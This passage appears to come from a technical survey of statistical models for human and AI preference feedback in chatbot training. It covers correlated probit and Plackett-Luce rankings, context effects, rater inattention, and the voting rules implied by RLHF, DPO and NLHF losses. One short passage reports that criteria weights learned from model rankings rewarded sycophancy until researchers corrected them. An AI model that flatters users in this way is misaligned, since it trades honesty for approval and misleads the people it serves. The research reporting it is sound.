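Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove this more generally for the *correlated probit*. This model extends Thurstone's by giving the utilities a joint normal distribution, with an average for each response and a covariance for each pair. They prove that, with three or more responses, infinitely many versions of the model predict the same paired comparisons, but that the ranking frequencies for every set of three responses identify the averages and covariances once we fix the zero and unit of the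 utility scale.

For three responses, the proof has five steps:

1. Only differences between utilities affect the ranking, so we can draw each rater's three utilities as a point in a plane. All the raters together form an oval cloud. Three lines through one point, where two of the utilities are equal, cut the plane into six slices, one for each ranking.
2. Stretch the plane until the cloud is round. The lines are still straight, but the angles between them now depend on the covariances.
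3. The win rate for each pair gives the distance from the center of the cloud to one of the lines.
4. Once we know the distances to two lines, the share of the cloud in a wedge between them always grows with the angle of the wedge. The observed share therefore determines the angle.
5. The three angles determine how much we stretched the plane. Undoing the stretch gives the averages and covariances.

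In the example, the cloud is centered on the point where the lines cross, so each slice's share is its angle divided by 360 degrees. With independent utilities, each of the six slices is 60 degrees. As A and A′ move closer together, the two slices with C in the middle shrink to zero and the other four grow to 90 degrees each.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues extend this to more responses by linking the groups of three through the pairs they share, which puts all the groups on one scale.

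A developer can work out the ranking frequencies from best-of-three picks only by also having paired comparisons. The chance of the ranking A, B, C is the chance that B beats C, minus the chance that B is the best of the three. Picks of 1/4 for A, 1/4 for A′ and 1/2 for C could mean that C is better, but the 50-50 splits in the paired comparisons rule that out. Even with both kinds of data, "A and A′ move together" is only one way to describe the result. Raters could instead agree about A and A′ but disagree widely about C, because adding the same random amount to all three utilities changes no choice.

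The number of rankings this method requires grows roughly with the square of the number of responses, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this growth. But their guarantee for the method is too conservative to use for planning, because it includes a factor of at least 6²⁴, or about 5 billion billion. Chatbots also rarely write the same response twice, so a developer would have to predict covariances from features of the text.

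The tests on real preferences used datasets about sushi, jokes and films. Each model was given one person's ranking of four items, then predicted which of two other items that person preferred. The table shows the median accuracy for four versions of the data.

| Data | Logit | Correlated probit from pairs | Correlated probit from threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
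| Netflix films | 61% | 56% | 61% |
| MovieLens films | 59% | 55% | 59% |

Groups of three clearly work better than pairs for fitting a correlated probit. But the plain logit, which ignores correlations, did about as well as the correlated probit. Of the 16 versions of the data, the probit did better on one, worse on one and the same on 14.

Correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. For a menu of one, every model chose fatty tuna. For a menu of two, the logit added ordinary tuna, which appeals to many of the same people. The correlated probit instead paired ordinary tuna with sea urchin, a food people tend to love or hate, and more people in the test group found their favorite on that menu. Estimating correlations might similarly help a developer who shows users several drafts, but there is less reason to do it when showing only one.

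### When the other options change the choice

Vote splitting by near-copies is an extreme case of the *similarity effect*, in which a new option takes most of its share from options that resemble it. Psychologists have documented two other ways that a batch can influence a choice.

In the *attraction effect*, adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. *Attraction to similar options* gives the example of a small popcorn for $3 and a large one for $6.50. Adding a medium popcorn for $7 makes the large one look like a good deal, and more people choose it. Similarly, a rater might choose a long and careful chatbot answer more often when the batch also contains a longer, sloppier version of it.

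No random utility model can produce the attraction effect. If a rater picks the large popcorn from all three sizes, it has the highest perceived utility, so she would also pick it if the medium one weren't there. Adding an option can therefore never raise another option's share. This limit applies to the correlated probit as well as the logit, although the correlated probit can explain the similarity effect.

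In the *compromise effect*, people favor the middle option. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Tversky and Itamar Simonson in which people split about evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-range one. When another group could also choose an expensive camera, about half chose the mid-range camera and a quarter chose each of the others. A random utility model can fit these numbers only if everyone who likes the expensive camera best ranks the mid-range one last, which is hard to believe.

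It is unclear how much these effects matter for chatbot feedback. In *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, people chose the inferior option in only 2 percent of trials, but its presence still shifted their other choices. Extreme options that made another option look like a compromise had a weaker effect. Some attempts to reproduce the attraction effect have failed, though Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) report in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* that it reappears consistently when researchers keep the main features of the original design. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022) found flaws in a common way of measuring these effects in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*. The popcorn and the cameras differed in just two attributes, such as price and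 quality, but chatbot responses differ in many, so raters may not notice that one is worse than another in every respect.

AI judges can show context effects too, but not always the same ones. Valkanova and Yordanov asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between job candidates. Adding a candidate slightly worse than an existing one usually made the better of the two more likely to win, and warning the models didn't remove the effect. In the system Rajput and colleagues tested, an option similar to the wrong answer took probability away from it, which is the similarity effect. A correction that works for one judge could therefore make another worse.

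Several models allow the batch to affect the choice. Seshadri and colleagues add a number for each ordered pair of options that measures how much the presence of one raises or lowers the utility of the other. In the batch with A′, for example, A′ would lower A's utility by log 2, or about 0.7, relative to B and C. The model omits interactions among three or more options, which keeps the number of parameters manageable.

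Seshadri and colleagues prove that batches of a single size can't identify these effects. For example, if raters pick the three responses in a batch 80, 10 and 10 percent of the time, the researchers' model allows any win rates when the same responses are compared in pairs. Choices from every possible batch of two different sizes are enough to identify the effects, provided that at least one size is neither two nor the total number of responses. So a developer who wants to estimate correlations or context effects should vary the batch size.

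Other models offer explanations for the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose a better one. In *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026), people rank the options on each attribute, and the inferior option changes the ranks of the others. In *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026), noticing the inferior option brings the better one to mind. Both models reproduce the effect, so a developer can't tell just from observing it which explanation is right.

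### Responses the rater never read

The logit model assumes that the rater considered every response in the batch. This is plausible for four images, which she can take in at a glance, but less so for four long answers.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed a cheaper bag with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both would conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

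Suppose four responses are equally good, but half of the raters read only the first two. The first two would each get 37.5 percent of the picks and the last two 12.5 percent each, so the logit would put the first two 1.1 units ahead. Shuffling the order for each rater removes this advantage, but large differences still look smaller than they are. A response so good that everyone who reads it picks it would get only 75 percent of the picks. If the other three split the rest equally, the logit would put it 2.2 units ahead of them, however much better it really was.

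Freedman and colleagues simulated people showing robots how to cross a grid, where the robots made various mistakes about which routes the people had considered. The most harmful mistakes occurred when the person had missed the best route but had considered others that the robot didn't know about. A rater who skips responses creates a milder problem, because everything she considered is in the batch. In the simulations, that kind of mistake tended to leave the robot too unsure of the person's preferences, but it can still lead to the wrong conclusion, as in the peanut example.

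A developer who knows which responses a rater read can leave the others out of the sum in the logit formula. The interface could show one response at a time and record which ones she opens. The correction works if she decided how many to read before she started. If she stops at the first response she likes, her pick will always be the last one she read, and the logit model will overestimate how much better it was than the ones before it.

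## Ranking every response in a batch

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on rankings because they produce comparisons faster than asking about one pair at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine responses gives 36 paired comparisons, whereas picking only the best gives eight.

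### A ranking as repeated picks

The usual model of a ranking is the *Plackett-Luce model*, named after Luce and the statistician Robin Plackett. It assumes the rater picks the best response from the batch, then the best of the rest, and so on until one is left. Each pick follows the multinomial logit, so independence of irrelevant alternatives holds at every step.

Suppose A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1, where a response's strength is the exponential of its utility. The rater picks A first with probability 3/6, then picks B over C with probability 2/3, so

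P(A, B, C) = 3/6 × 2/3 = 0.333

For a longer ranking, we multiply together one such fraction for each position except the last. Each fraction is the strength of the response in that position divided by the total strength of that response and every response ranked below it.

The rater doesn't have to make the picks one by one. If Gumbel noise is a race between alarms, as in the derivation of Bradley-Terry, the ranking is the order in which the alarms go off. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so after A's alarm goes off, B's is as likely to beat C's as it was at the start. Sorting one set of noisy impressions therefore gives each ranking the same probability as picking repeatedly with fresh noise. Ragain and Ugander (2018), in *Choosing to Rank*, note that other random utility models lack this property.

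The model also implies that the order of any subset of the ranked responses follows Plackett-Luce with the same strengths, as *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) points out. Each pair therefore follows the Bradley-Terry model.

### Starting from the worst

A rater might instead discard the worst response, then the worst of the rest. Suppose the probability of discarding a response is inversely proportional to its strength, so A, B and C have weights of 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The rater discards C first with probability 6/11 and then B with probability 3/5. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.327 instead of 0.333, and some other orders change more.

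| Order | Best first | Worst first |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 33.3% | 32.7% |
| A, C, B | 16.7% | 20.5% |
| B, A, C | 25.0% | 21.8% |
| B, C, A | 8.3% | 12.1% |
| C, A, B | 10.0% | 6.8% |
| C, B, A | 6.7% | 6.1% |

Luce proved that, with three or more responses, the two procedures give the same probabilities only if every order is equally likely, whatever strengths each one uses. Gumbel noise has its long tail on the high side, so a rater who ranks from best to worst sometimes finds a poor response brilliant but seldom finds a good one terrible. The reverse is true of a rater who ranks from worst to best.

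In both columns, A finishes above B 60 percent of the time, A above C 75 percent, and B above C 67 percent, so the two columns can't be distinguished from pairs alone. A developer who splits the rankings into pairs will recover the right strengths either way, but one who fits Plackett-Luce to whole rankings from a worst-first rater will place C about 0.08 units of utility too close to A and B, however many rankings there are.

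Ragain and Ugander found that worst-first models fit a well-known set of sushi rankings slightly better than best-first models do. InstructGPT's interface had a slot for each rank, which labelers could presumably fill in any order. Recording that order would show which procedure each labeler followed.

### What 36 pairs are worth

Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking can carry at most log₂(9!), or about 18.5 bits. Thirty-six independent yes-or-no answers could carry 36 bits. The table compares the maximum number of bits for several labels.

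| Label | Bits, four responses | Bits, nine responses |
|---|---|---|
| Best only | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Best and worst | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| A thumb for each response | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Full ranking | 4.6 | 18.5 |

These figures are upper limits on the information a label can carry, and they don't measure how much it reveals about the rater's preferences. A rater who puts nine responses in random order still produces the full 18.5 bits, but the ranking reveals nothing about which responses they prefer.

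A better measure is how precisely a ranking estimates the utility differences. If the responses are about equally good and Plackett-Luce holds, a pick from m responses is worth 2 × (1 − 1/m) separate paired comparisons. A ranking is a series of such picks, so a ranking of four is worth 3.8 comparisons rather than the 6 pairs it contains, and a ranking of nine is worth 12.3 rather than 36.

The shortfall arises because pairs from one ranking share responses. If A, B and C are equally good, A beats each of the others half the time. If those comparisons were independent, A would beat both a quarter of the time, but A comes first in a third of rankings. Only pairs with no response in common are independent under the model, and nine responses can be split into at most four such pairs. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses this independence to reduce the number of questions a learner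 must ask, but expresses doubt that people behave that way. If a batch contained several copies of A and of B, a person would be unlikely to judge each copy of A against each copy of B separately.

When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, this dependence made its reward model overfit in a single pass, because each response in a ranking of nine appeared in eight pairs. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step solved the problem. It also saved computation, because the model had to process each response only once. The loss divides by the number of pairs, apparently to give every ranking the same total weight. This is cautious, because a ranking of nine is worth about three times as much as a ranking of four.

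Developers can instead fit Plackett-Luce to the whole ranking. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that both methods converge on the true utilities if the model holds, and that fitting whole rankings is more precise given enough data. The gain is modest. When the responses are equally good, splitting requires about 6 percent more rankings of four, or 14 percent more rankings of nine, to reach the same precision. A developer who doesn't know how raters built their rankings might willingly collect the extra rankings to protect against the worst-first error.

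Splitting also works for other kinds of noise. Alovisetti and colleagues study *log-concave* noise, a family that includes normal and Gumbel noise but excludes distributions in which extreme errors are common. Their method splits each ranking into pairs and collects rankings until there is enough evidence to order every pair whose utilities differ by at least ε. It requires only an upper limit V on the variance of the noise. The number of rankings required grows as V/ε², so halving ε quadruples it. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can do better in the worst case.

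If raters report only the winner of each batch, the number of observations needed rises to V/ε² divided by the weakest response's probability of winning. For utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 under logit noise, the weakest response wins 3.2 percent of the time, which suggests about 31 times as many observations as with full rankings, ignoring constants and logarithms. The gap narrows if the developer only cares which response is best. Both results also assume that people judge the same batch many times with equal care, but most chatbot batches are ranked only once.

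### How developers use rankings now

OpenAI's account of GPT-4 briefly describes the same process as InstructGPT's, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies train their models. Newer methods can skip the reward model. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes how to put DPO's implied rewards into the Plackett-Luce formula, so that training makes the observed order more likely. Another method, RRHF, penalizes the chatbot when its probabilities for the responses don't match the ranking.

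The rater may also be a model. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into 329 scoring criteria, such as whether a response overstates its certainty. Three open models each ranked a set of responses and scored them on 89 of these criteria. The researchers then found the criterion weights that best predicted the rankings. The weights make the reward easy to inspect. For example, the researchers found that the weights rewarded sycophancy and corrected them before training.

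However, different weights can predict the same rankings, so the weights need to be interpreted with care. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (Zhao, Liu and Xia, 2020) gives an example with two cars, where the more expensive one also has better mileage. Two sets of weights predict exactly the same choices, even though one implies that a high price puts richer buyers off more and the other implies that it attracts them more. Gaebler and colleagues generated responses that varied along the behaviors of interest, which should reduce this problem.

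### Ties and muddled middles

A full ranking requires the rater to compare every response with every other, even when one is more accurate and another kinder. It also rules out circular preferences. If a rater would choose A over B, B over C and C over A when asked about each pair, any ranking of the three must reverse at least one of those choices.

A strict ranking has no ties either. InstructGPT's interface encouraged labelers to declare ties when responses seemed similar in quality, but OpenAI dropped the tied pairs before training. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) describes software for an extension of Plackett-Luce that keeps ties. Raters can also stop after placing their favorites, and the formula then stops after the same number of picks.

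Plackett-Luce also assumes that the utilities and the amount of noise stay the same at every pick. Even when this is true, middle ranks will look less reliable than the top and bottom ranks, because a response in the middle can swap places with neighbors on both sides. If four responses have utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the best comes first 64 percent of the time and the worst comes last 70 percent of the time, but the second-best comes second only 46 percent of the time and the third-best comes third only 48 percent. Inconsistent middle ranks therefore don't prove that raters stopped paying attention.

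Some evidence suggests that the assumption fails below first place. Ragain and Ugander compared Plackett-Luce with models that let the remaining options influence each pick, using data on sushi, elections, car races and search results. The richer models predicted first place about as well as Plackett-Luce did, and later places much better. The difference could reflect context effects as well as carelessness, and car races involve no rater.

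Evidence of fatigue is weaker. Zhu and colleagues cite advice, based on the limits of human memory, to rank no more than seven options, and InstructGPT's longest batches exceeded that. Of 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered a survey, six agreed that the work was repetitive and seven disagreed, but the survey didn't measure whether their rankings got worse. A developer could test for fatigue by asking raters to rank some batches again at the end of a session.

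If lower positions turn out to be noisier, the developer can give them less weight. *Learning Rank Functionals* (2014) describes a version of the Plackett-Luce fit with a separate weight for each position. It was designed for search engines, where the first few results matter most, but the weights could also reduce the influence of careless picks.

*Best-worst scaling*, which the marketing researcher Jordan Louviere developed in the late 1980s, asks only for the best and worst responses and leaves the middle unranked. This determines the order within five of the six pairs when there are four responses, and 15 of the 36 when there are nine. The format needs its own model. In a common one, the rater picks the best and worst together, and the chance of naming A best and C worst is proportional to A's strength divided by C's. With strengths 3, 2 and 1, the order A, B, C then has probability 0.375.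 Unlike the worst-first procedure, this model also changes the pairwise probabilities, since A finishes above B 62.5 percent of the time instead of 60.

### Tastes that picks can't reveal

Full rankings show how often each order occurs among raters. With three responses, a developer could also work out these frequencies from best-of-three picks and paired comparisons, but with four or more, even unlimited picks from every possible subset may not be enough.

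Suppose A is a good formal letter, B a good casual one, C a bad formal one and D a bad casual one.

| | Half of the raters | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent tastes | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Mixed tastes | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

In the first case, half the raters prefer formal letters throughout and half prefer casual ones. In the second, every rater's preference between the styles reverses when the letters are bad. Both cases produce the same picks from every subset. A and B split the picks whenever both are present, either one always beats C and D, and C and D split the picks when they are alone. A developer who wants to personalize the chatbot needs to know which case is true. They could find out from one full ranking per rater, or from two picks per rater, one between A and B and one between C and D, as long as the records link both picks to the same person.

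Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, credits the general result to a 1998 paper by Peter Fishburn. Restricting the preferences people can have sometimes removes the ambiguity. One such restriction is that options have monetary costs and utility is quasi-linear, as Whitfill and Slocum assumed for payments.

Collecting full rankings doesn't help if the analyst fits a model that ignores the difference. *Learning Rich Rankings* (2023) notes that Plackett-Luce distributions center on a single order. A Plackett-Luce model fitted to either case above would give A and B equal utilities, give C and D equal but much lower utilities, and predict each of the four orders in the table 25 percent of the time. A mixture model avoids this by giving each group of raters its own utilities. Zhao and colleagues show that mixtures aren't always identified, although with two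 groups the unidentified cases can be rare.

### What a ranking leaves out

Models trained on rankings do not learn an absolute scale of reward, and neither do models trained on pairs. Adding a constant to every score leaves the Plackett-Luce probabilities unchanged, as *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is therefore mistaken when it states that rankings, unlike pairs, teach a model an absolute scale. OpenAI had to choose a zero for InstructGPT's reward model, and it used the average score of responses that its labelers had written themselves.

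A single ranking, like a single comparison, is purely ordinal, so the same guide is wrong to state that a ranking captures how much better the first response is than the third.

A rater could give the utilities a meaningful zero by placing a "good enough" marker somewhere in the ranking. The model would treat the marker as one more response, with a utility equal to the rater's threshold. *ResponseRank* similarly adds an artificial item with a score of zero below all the comparisons it ranks by strength.

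Without such a marker, rankings describe a person's preferences only relative to that person's other preferences. Psychologists call such data *ipsative*. Every rater's ranks for four responses add up to 10. A rater who puts A third may still like it more than a rater who puts it first, because she may love all four. The fixed total also distorts correlations. If the ranks of four responses vary equally, the correlations between them must average −1/3, so an analyst could easily conclude that people who like one response tend to dislike the others.

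Personality tests that make people rank statements about themselves have the same problem, because an employer wants to know whether one applicant is more organized than another. In 2011 the psychometricians Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares proposed the *Thurstonian item response model* as a solution. It assumes that each statement's utility depends on an underlying trait, and it uses statements that reflect their traits to different degrees.

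For chatbots, the traits could be how much a rater values accuracy, a, and kindness, k, each relative to the average person. Suppose the utility gap between two responses is a − k for one pair and 2a − k for another. If a rater's choices imply gaps of 1 and 3, then a must be 2 and k must be 1. If every gap had the form a − k, her choices wouldn't distinguish her from someone with a = 1 and k = 0, so the method needs varied responses. It also needs enough raters to estimate how strongly each response reflects each quality. It can then show that one rater cares more about accuracy than another, but not whether either found any response good enough.

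## Combining raters who want different things

Some raters care more about accuracy and others about kindness, but most developers train one chatbot for all of them. Fitting a single set of scores to everyone's labels settles their disagreements by some rule, even if nobody chose it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) treats the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, as an implicit voting rule. For the common formats, we can work out which voting rule the loss function implements.

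### The voting rule behind each format

For comparisons, the rule depends on the *Borda score*, the chance that a rater prefers a response to a randomly drawn rival. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted a voting method based on it in the 18th century. Suppose every response can have any score, and the developer collects unlimited comparisons, drawing both responses in each pair at random from one pool. Bradley-Terry scores then rank the responses by Borda score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof:

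1. The fit chooses the scores r that minimize the average of −P(y over z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over random pairs y and z. P(y over z) is how often raters prefer y, and σ is the logistic curve.
2. At the minimum, the slope of this average with respect to r(y) is zero. That requires the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over z to equal the average of P(y over z) over z, which is y's Borda score. (If the draw picks y twice, y gets half a win.)
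3. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z. This function is the same for every response and rises with t. Since y's Borda score equals f(r(y)), a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher r.

In the example of 100 raters, B beats A 60 percent of the time and beats C 65 percent of the time, so its Borda score is the average, 0.625. C scores 0.475 and A scores 0.40. If every pair is equally common, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores are 0.61 for B, 0.20 for C and 0 for A. These scores reproduce each response's average win rate but are slightly off for every pair. For example, they predict that B beats A 65 percent of the time and beats C 60 percent of the time.

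Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, RLHF would train the chatbot to give the Borda winner every time. With the penalty, RLHF raises the Borda winner's probability by a larger factor than any other response's. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's implied rewards also follow the Borda order.

Some developers show each pair to several raters and keep only the majority's choice. With enough raters, a 60 percent win rate becomes 100 percent, so a response's average win rate depends only on how many rivals it beats. Ranking by that number is *Copeland's rule*, which can disagree with Borda. In Xing's example, A beats B and C by 60 to 40 each and B beats C by 88 to 12, so Borda puts B first but Copeland puts A first. With majority labels from three raters per pair, B's average win rate is 66 percent to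 A's 65, but with five raters A leads by 68 to 65. Majority labels also make the sizes of the differences meaningless. If one response wins every comparison, fitting pushes its score up without limit, and the final gap depends on when training stops.

For thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, fitting a separate score to each response with one shared threshold gives the log-odds of its approval rate, so responses are ranked as in approval voting. For picks from a full batch, a response's logit score is the logarithm of its share of the picks, so responses are ranked as in *plurality voting*, where the most common favorite wins.

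| Labels and fit | Rule | Result for the 100 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, Bradley-Terry | Borda | B 0.625, C 0.475, A 0.40 |
| Majority choice for each pair | Copeland | B 2 wins, C 1, A 0 |
| Thumbs, one shared threshold | Approval | C wins at threshold 5, B at threshold 2 |
| Best of the batch, logit | Plurality | A 40, C 35, B 25 |
| Full rankings, Plackett-Luce | No standard name | Strengths of B 0.5, C 0.3, A 0.2 |

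When raters pick their favorite response from random batches smaller than the full set, the win rates fall between Borda and plurality scores. Suppose there are four responses and each rater has a fixed order. In pairs, a rater's first to fourth choices win 100, 67, 33 and 0 percent of the batches they appear in. In batches of three, they win 100, 33, 0 and 0 percent. Larger batches therefore favor responses that some raters rank first over responses that many rank second.

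### Why average utility stays hidden

None of these rules directly maximizes average utility, which many developers would consider the natural goal. Shirali and colleagues argue for this goal on the grounds that comparisons don't reveal any rater's zero point. A rule such as "help the worst-off rater" would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of zero points, but comparing averages doesn't require raters to share a zero point. The noise in each rater's answers still sets the unit for their utility, so a rater who answers more consistently counts for more in the average.

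Unfortunately, pooled comparisons can't reliably show which response has the higher average. In both populations below, raters follow the Bradley-Terry model.

| Population | Share of raters | Utility of A minus utility of B | How often they choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Everyone | 0.21 | 55.3% |
| Second | Three quarters | 1 | 73.1% |
| | One quarter | −4 | 1.8% |

In the second population, A's overall win rate is 0.75 × 73.1 + 0.25 × 1.8 = 55.3 percent, the same as in the first. But A's average utility is 0.21 higher than B's in the first population and 0.25 lower in the second. If each rater gives one anonymous label, the developer can't tell which population she has, however many labels she collects.

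This happens because the response rule is curved. Moving from a gap of −1 to a gap of −4 quadruples the loss of utility but reduces the chance of choosing A only from 27 percent to 2 percent. If that chance were a straight-line function of the gap, the average win rate would give the average gap directly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) recalls a simpler model in which people vote for each response with probability equal to its utility. In that model, counting votes is enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

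Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved a version of this limit for raters who always choose the response they prefer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang extended it to Bradley-Terry raters, and Shirali and colleagues to other smooth response rules. Pooled comparisons don't reveal the mix of rankings in the population either. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) derives upper bounds on the share of people who like each response best. For example, everyone whose favorite is A must prefer A to each rival, so if A's lowest win rate is 40 percent, at most 40 percent of raters with fixed preferences can like it best.

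### What more labels per rater can buy

Recording who gave each label recovers some of the missing information. Suppose the developer of the second population's chatbot could assemble panels of three people from the majority and one from the minority. All four would choose A in 0.7 percent of panels and B in 1.9 percent. The odds of A over B among unanimous panels are therefore exp(1 + 1 + 1 − 4), from which the developer can calculate the sum of the four gaps, and that sum correctly favors B.

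Shirali and colleagues prove that training on unanimous panels produces the chatbot with the highest average utility, after allowing for the usual penalty. In their experiment with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, using only unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 percent. But each panel must include a rater of every type, and in the example above the method would discard 97 percent of panels. They also prove that, with more than three types, no method that trains the chatbot directly on such labels can use the split panels and still guarantee finding the best chatbot. A developer could instead train a reward model for each type and average the scores.

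A less demanding method collects two labels from each rater. The second label makes it possible to estimate how much win rates vary from rater to rater, the persistent disagreement described earlier. Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct DPO. In a simulation with three types, the correction moved the chatbot closer to the best one, but it can increase the error when disagreement is lopsided. In the second population, it would raise the estimated gap from 0.21 to 0.35, even though the true average is −0.25.

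If raters' utilities have some structure, two comparisons per rater can reveal the full distribution of their preferences. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response. They also assume that every rater's vector of weights has the same length, and that the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any combination of features. Under these conditions, one comparison per rater identifies the average weights, and two identify the whole distribution of weights. The first result is consistent with the limit above because equal vector lengths fix how strongly each person cares overall, and answers about other pairs then supply the missing information.

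The second comparison helps because, like asking a rater twice, it distinguishes firm but opposite preferences from indifference. Ge and colleagues find that a single comparison can be enough if raters also report whether their preference is strong.

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) don't assume any such structure. They ask how often the same person must compare the same two models on the same task before a developer can rank models by average utility. If Δ is the smallest difference between two models' average utilities, the necessary and sufficient number of repeats grows like log(1/Δ), so halving Δ adds only a constant number. Estimating each person's utilities and averaging them can require a number of repeats that grows like 1/Δ².

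One of their better methods relies on the identity

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = the sum of (pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ) ÷ k over k = 1, 2, 3, …

where p is one person's chance of choosing A. The left side is her utility gap in units of the noise. On the right, pᵏ is the chance that she chooses A k times in a row, which the developer can estimate from k repeats. Stopping after d repeats leaves out the later terms, which shrink exponentially.

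The number of repeats can still be large when some preferences are strong. For the second population, this method needs about 14 repeats per person before its average has the right sign. Another of Aiyer and Shao's methods randomizes the number of repeats and needs only a constant number on average, but some people must answer many times. They note that Chatbot Arena's data from January 2024 had fewer than three votes per user across all tasks. Repeats also help less if people remember their earlier answers.

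### How much utility a method can lose

Even if a developer can't find the response with the highest average utility, she may be able to find one that is nearly as good. *Distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method can lose half of the available utility.

Gölz and colleagues let each person's utilities lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone with utilities u(x) and u(y) chooses x over y with probability σ(β × (u(x) − u(y))), where β measures how reliably people choose the better response. With unlimited data but one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

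D = (β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many responses. D is the slope of the response curve at a gap of 0, divided by its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1. It is large when the curve flattens early, because strong preferences then look much like moderate ones.

The proof uses one special response, a. A minority values a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the majority values a at 0 and the others slightly. For example, suppose β = 5, the minority is 19.9 percent of people, and the majority values the other responses at 0.1. Every comparison then splits 50-50. The average utility is 0.199 for a and 0.080 for each of the others, but the labels don't distinguish a from the rest.

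Gölz and colleagues prove that ordinary reward learning without a penalty for drifting has a distortion of at most D². For large β, the distortion is at least about β, which is about twice D.

| β | Choice of a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | D | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) achieves D exactly, the best possible guarantee. It doesn't reduce preferences to one score per response. The developer trains a model to predict P(y over z) for any two responses, then looks for the policy π, meaning the chatbot's probabilities of giving each response, that solves

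maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

where π′ is any rival policy and P(π over π′) is how often people prefer a response from π to one from π′. In practice, the chatbot trains against versions of itself. If one response beats every other by a majority, NLHF always gives that response. Otherwise it can mix several. Suppose A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 65 to 35, and C beats A by 70 to 30. NLHF would then give A 33 percent of the time, B 44 percent and C 22 percent, and no rival policy would beat this mixture more than half the time.

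Because of that property, the NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that any policy that does this has at least 1/D of the other's average utility, which gives the guarantee.

NLHF can't recover information that the labels lack. In the second population above, it would choose A, because A wins 55 percent of comparisons. If each person's less preferred response is worth 0, A provides only three quarters of B's average utility. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that an NLHF model beat an RLHF model 59.8 percent of the time on summarization. It also notes that NLHF is harder to optimize, because it requires finding a maximum and a minimum together.

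### When the penalty makes things worse

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't weaken NLHF's guarantee, provided we compare NLHF's policy only with policies that drift no further. For RLHF, however, Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which distortion grows exponentially with β. The distortion can be unbounded if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently.

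In the exponential case, nearly all comparisons involve a popular response c that the starting model almost never writes. The chatbot must effectively choose between a, which most people like a little, and b, which a tiny minority loves. Both usually lose to c, but b loses slightly less often, so the fit gives b the higher score. RLHF then trains the chatbot to write b, although a has a much higher average utility.

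In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth to this mismatch between the responses in the data and the responses the starting model writes. They study RLHF with limits on the size of rewards. If the two sets of responses have the same distribution, distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for the best possible method. Developers can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons between responses from the model they are about to train.

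Distortion is a poor forecast of what a developer will lose, because it measures the loss for the worst population the assumptions allow. It is also a ratio, so it depends on where zero utility is set, which comparisons can't determine. For example, if every utility were between 0.5 and 1, no method could have a distortion above 2.

### Different responses for different groups

A developer who knows something about each user can give different users different policies. In the second population, giving B to the quarter who strongly prefer it and A to everyone else would beat giving everyone the same response.

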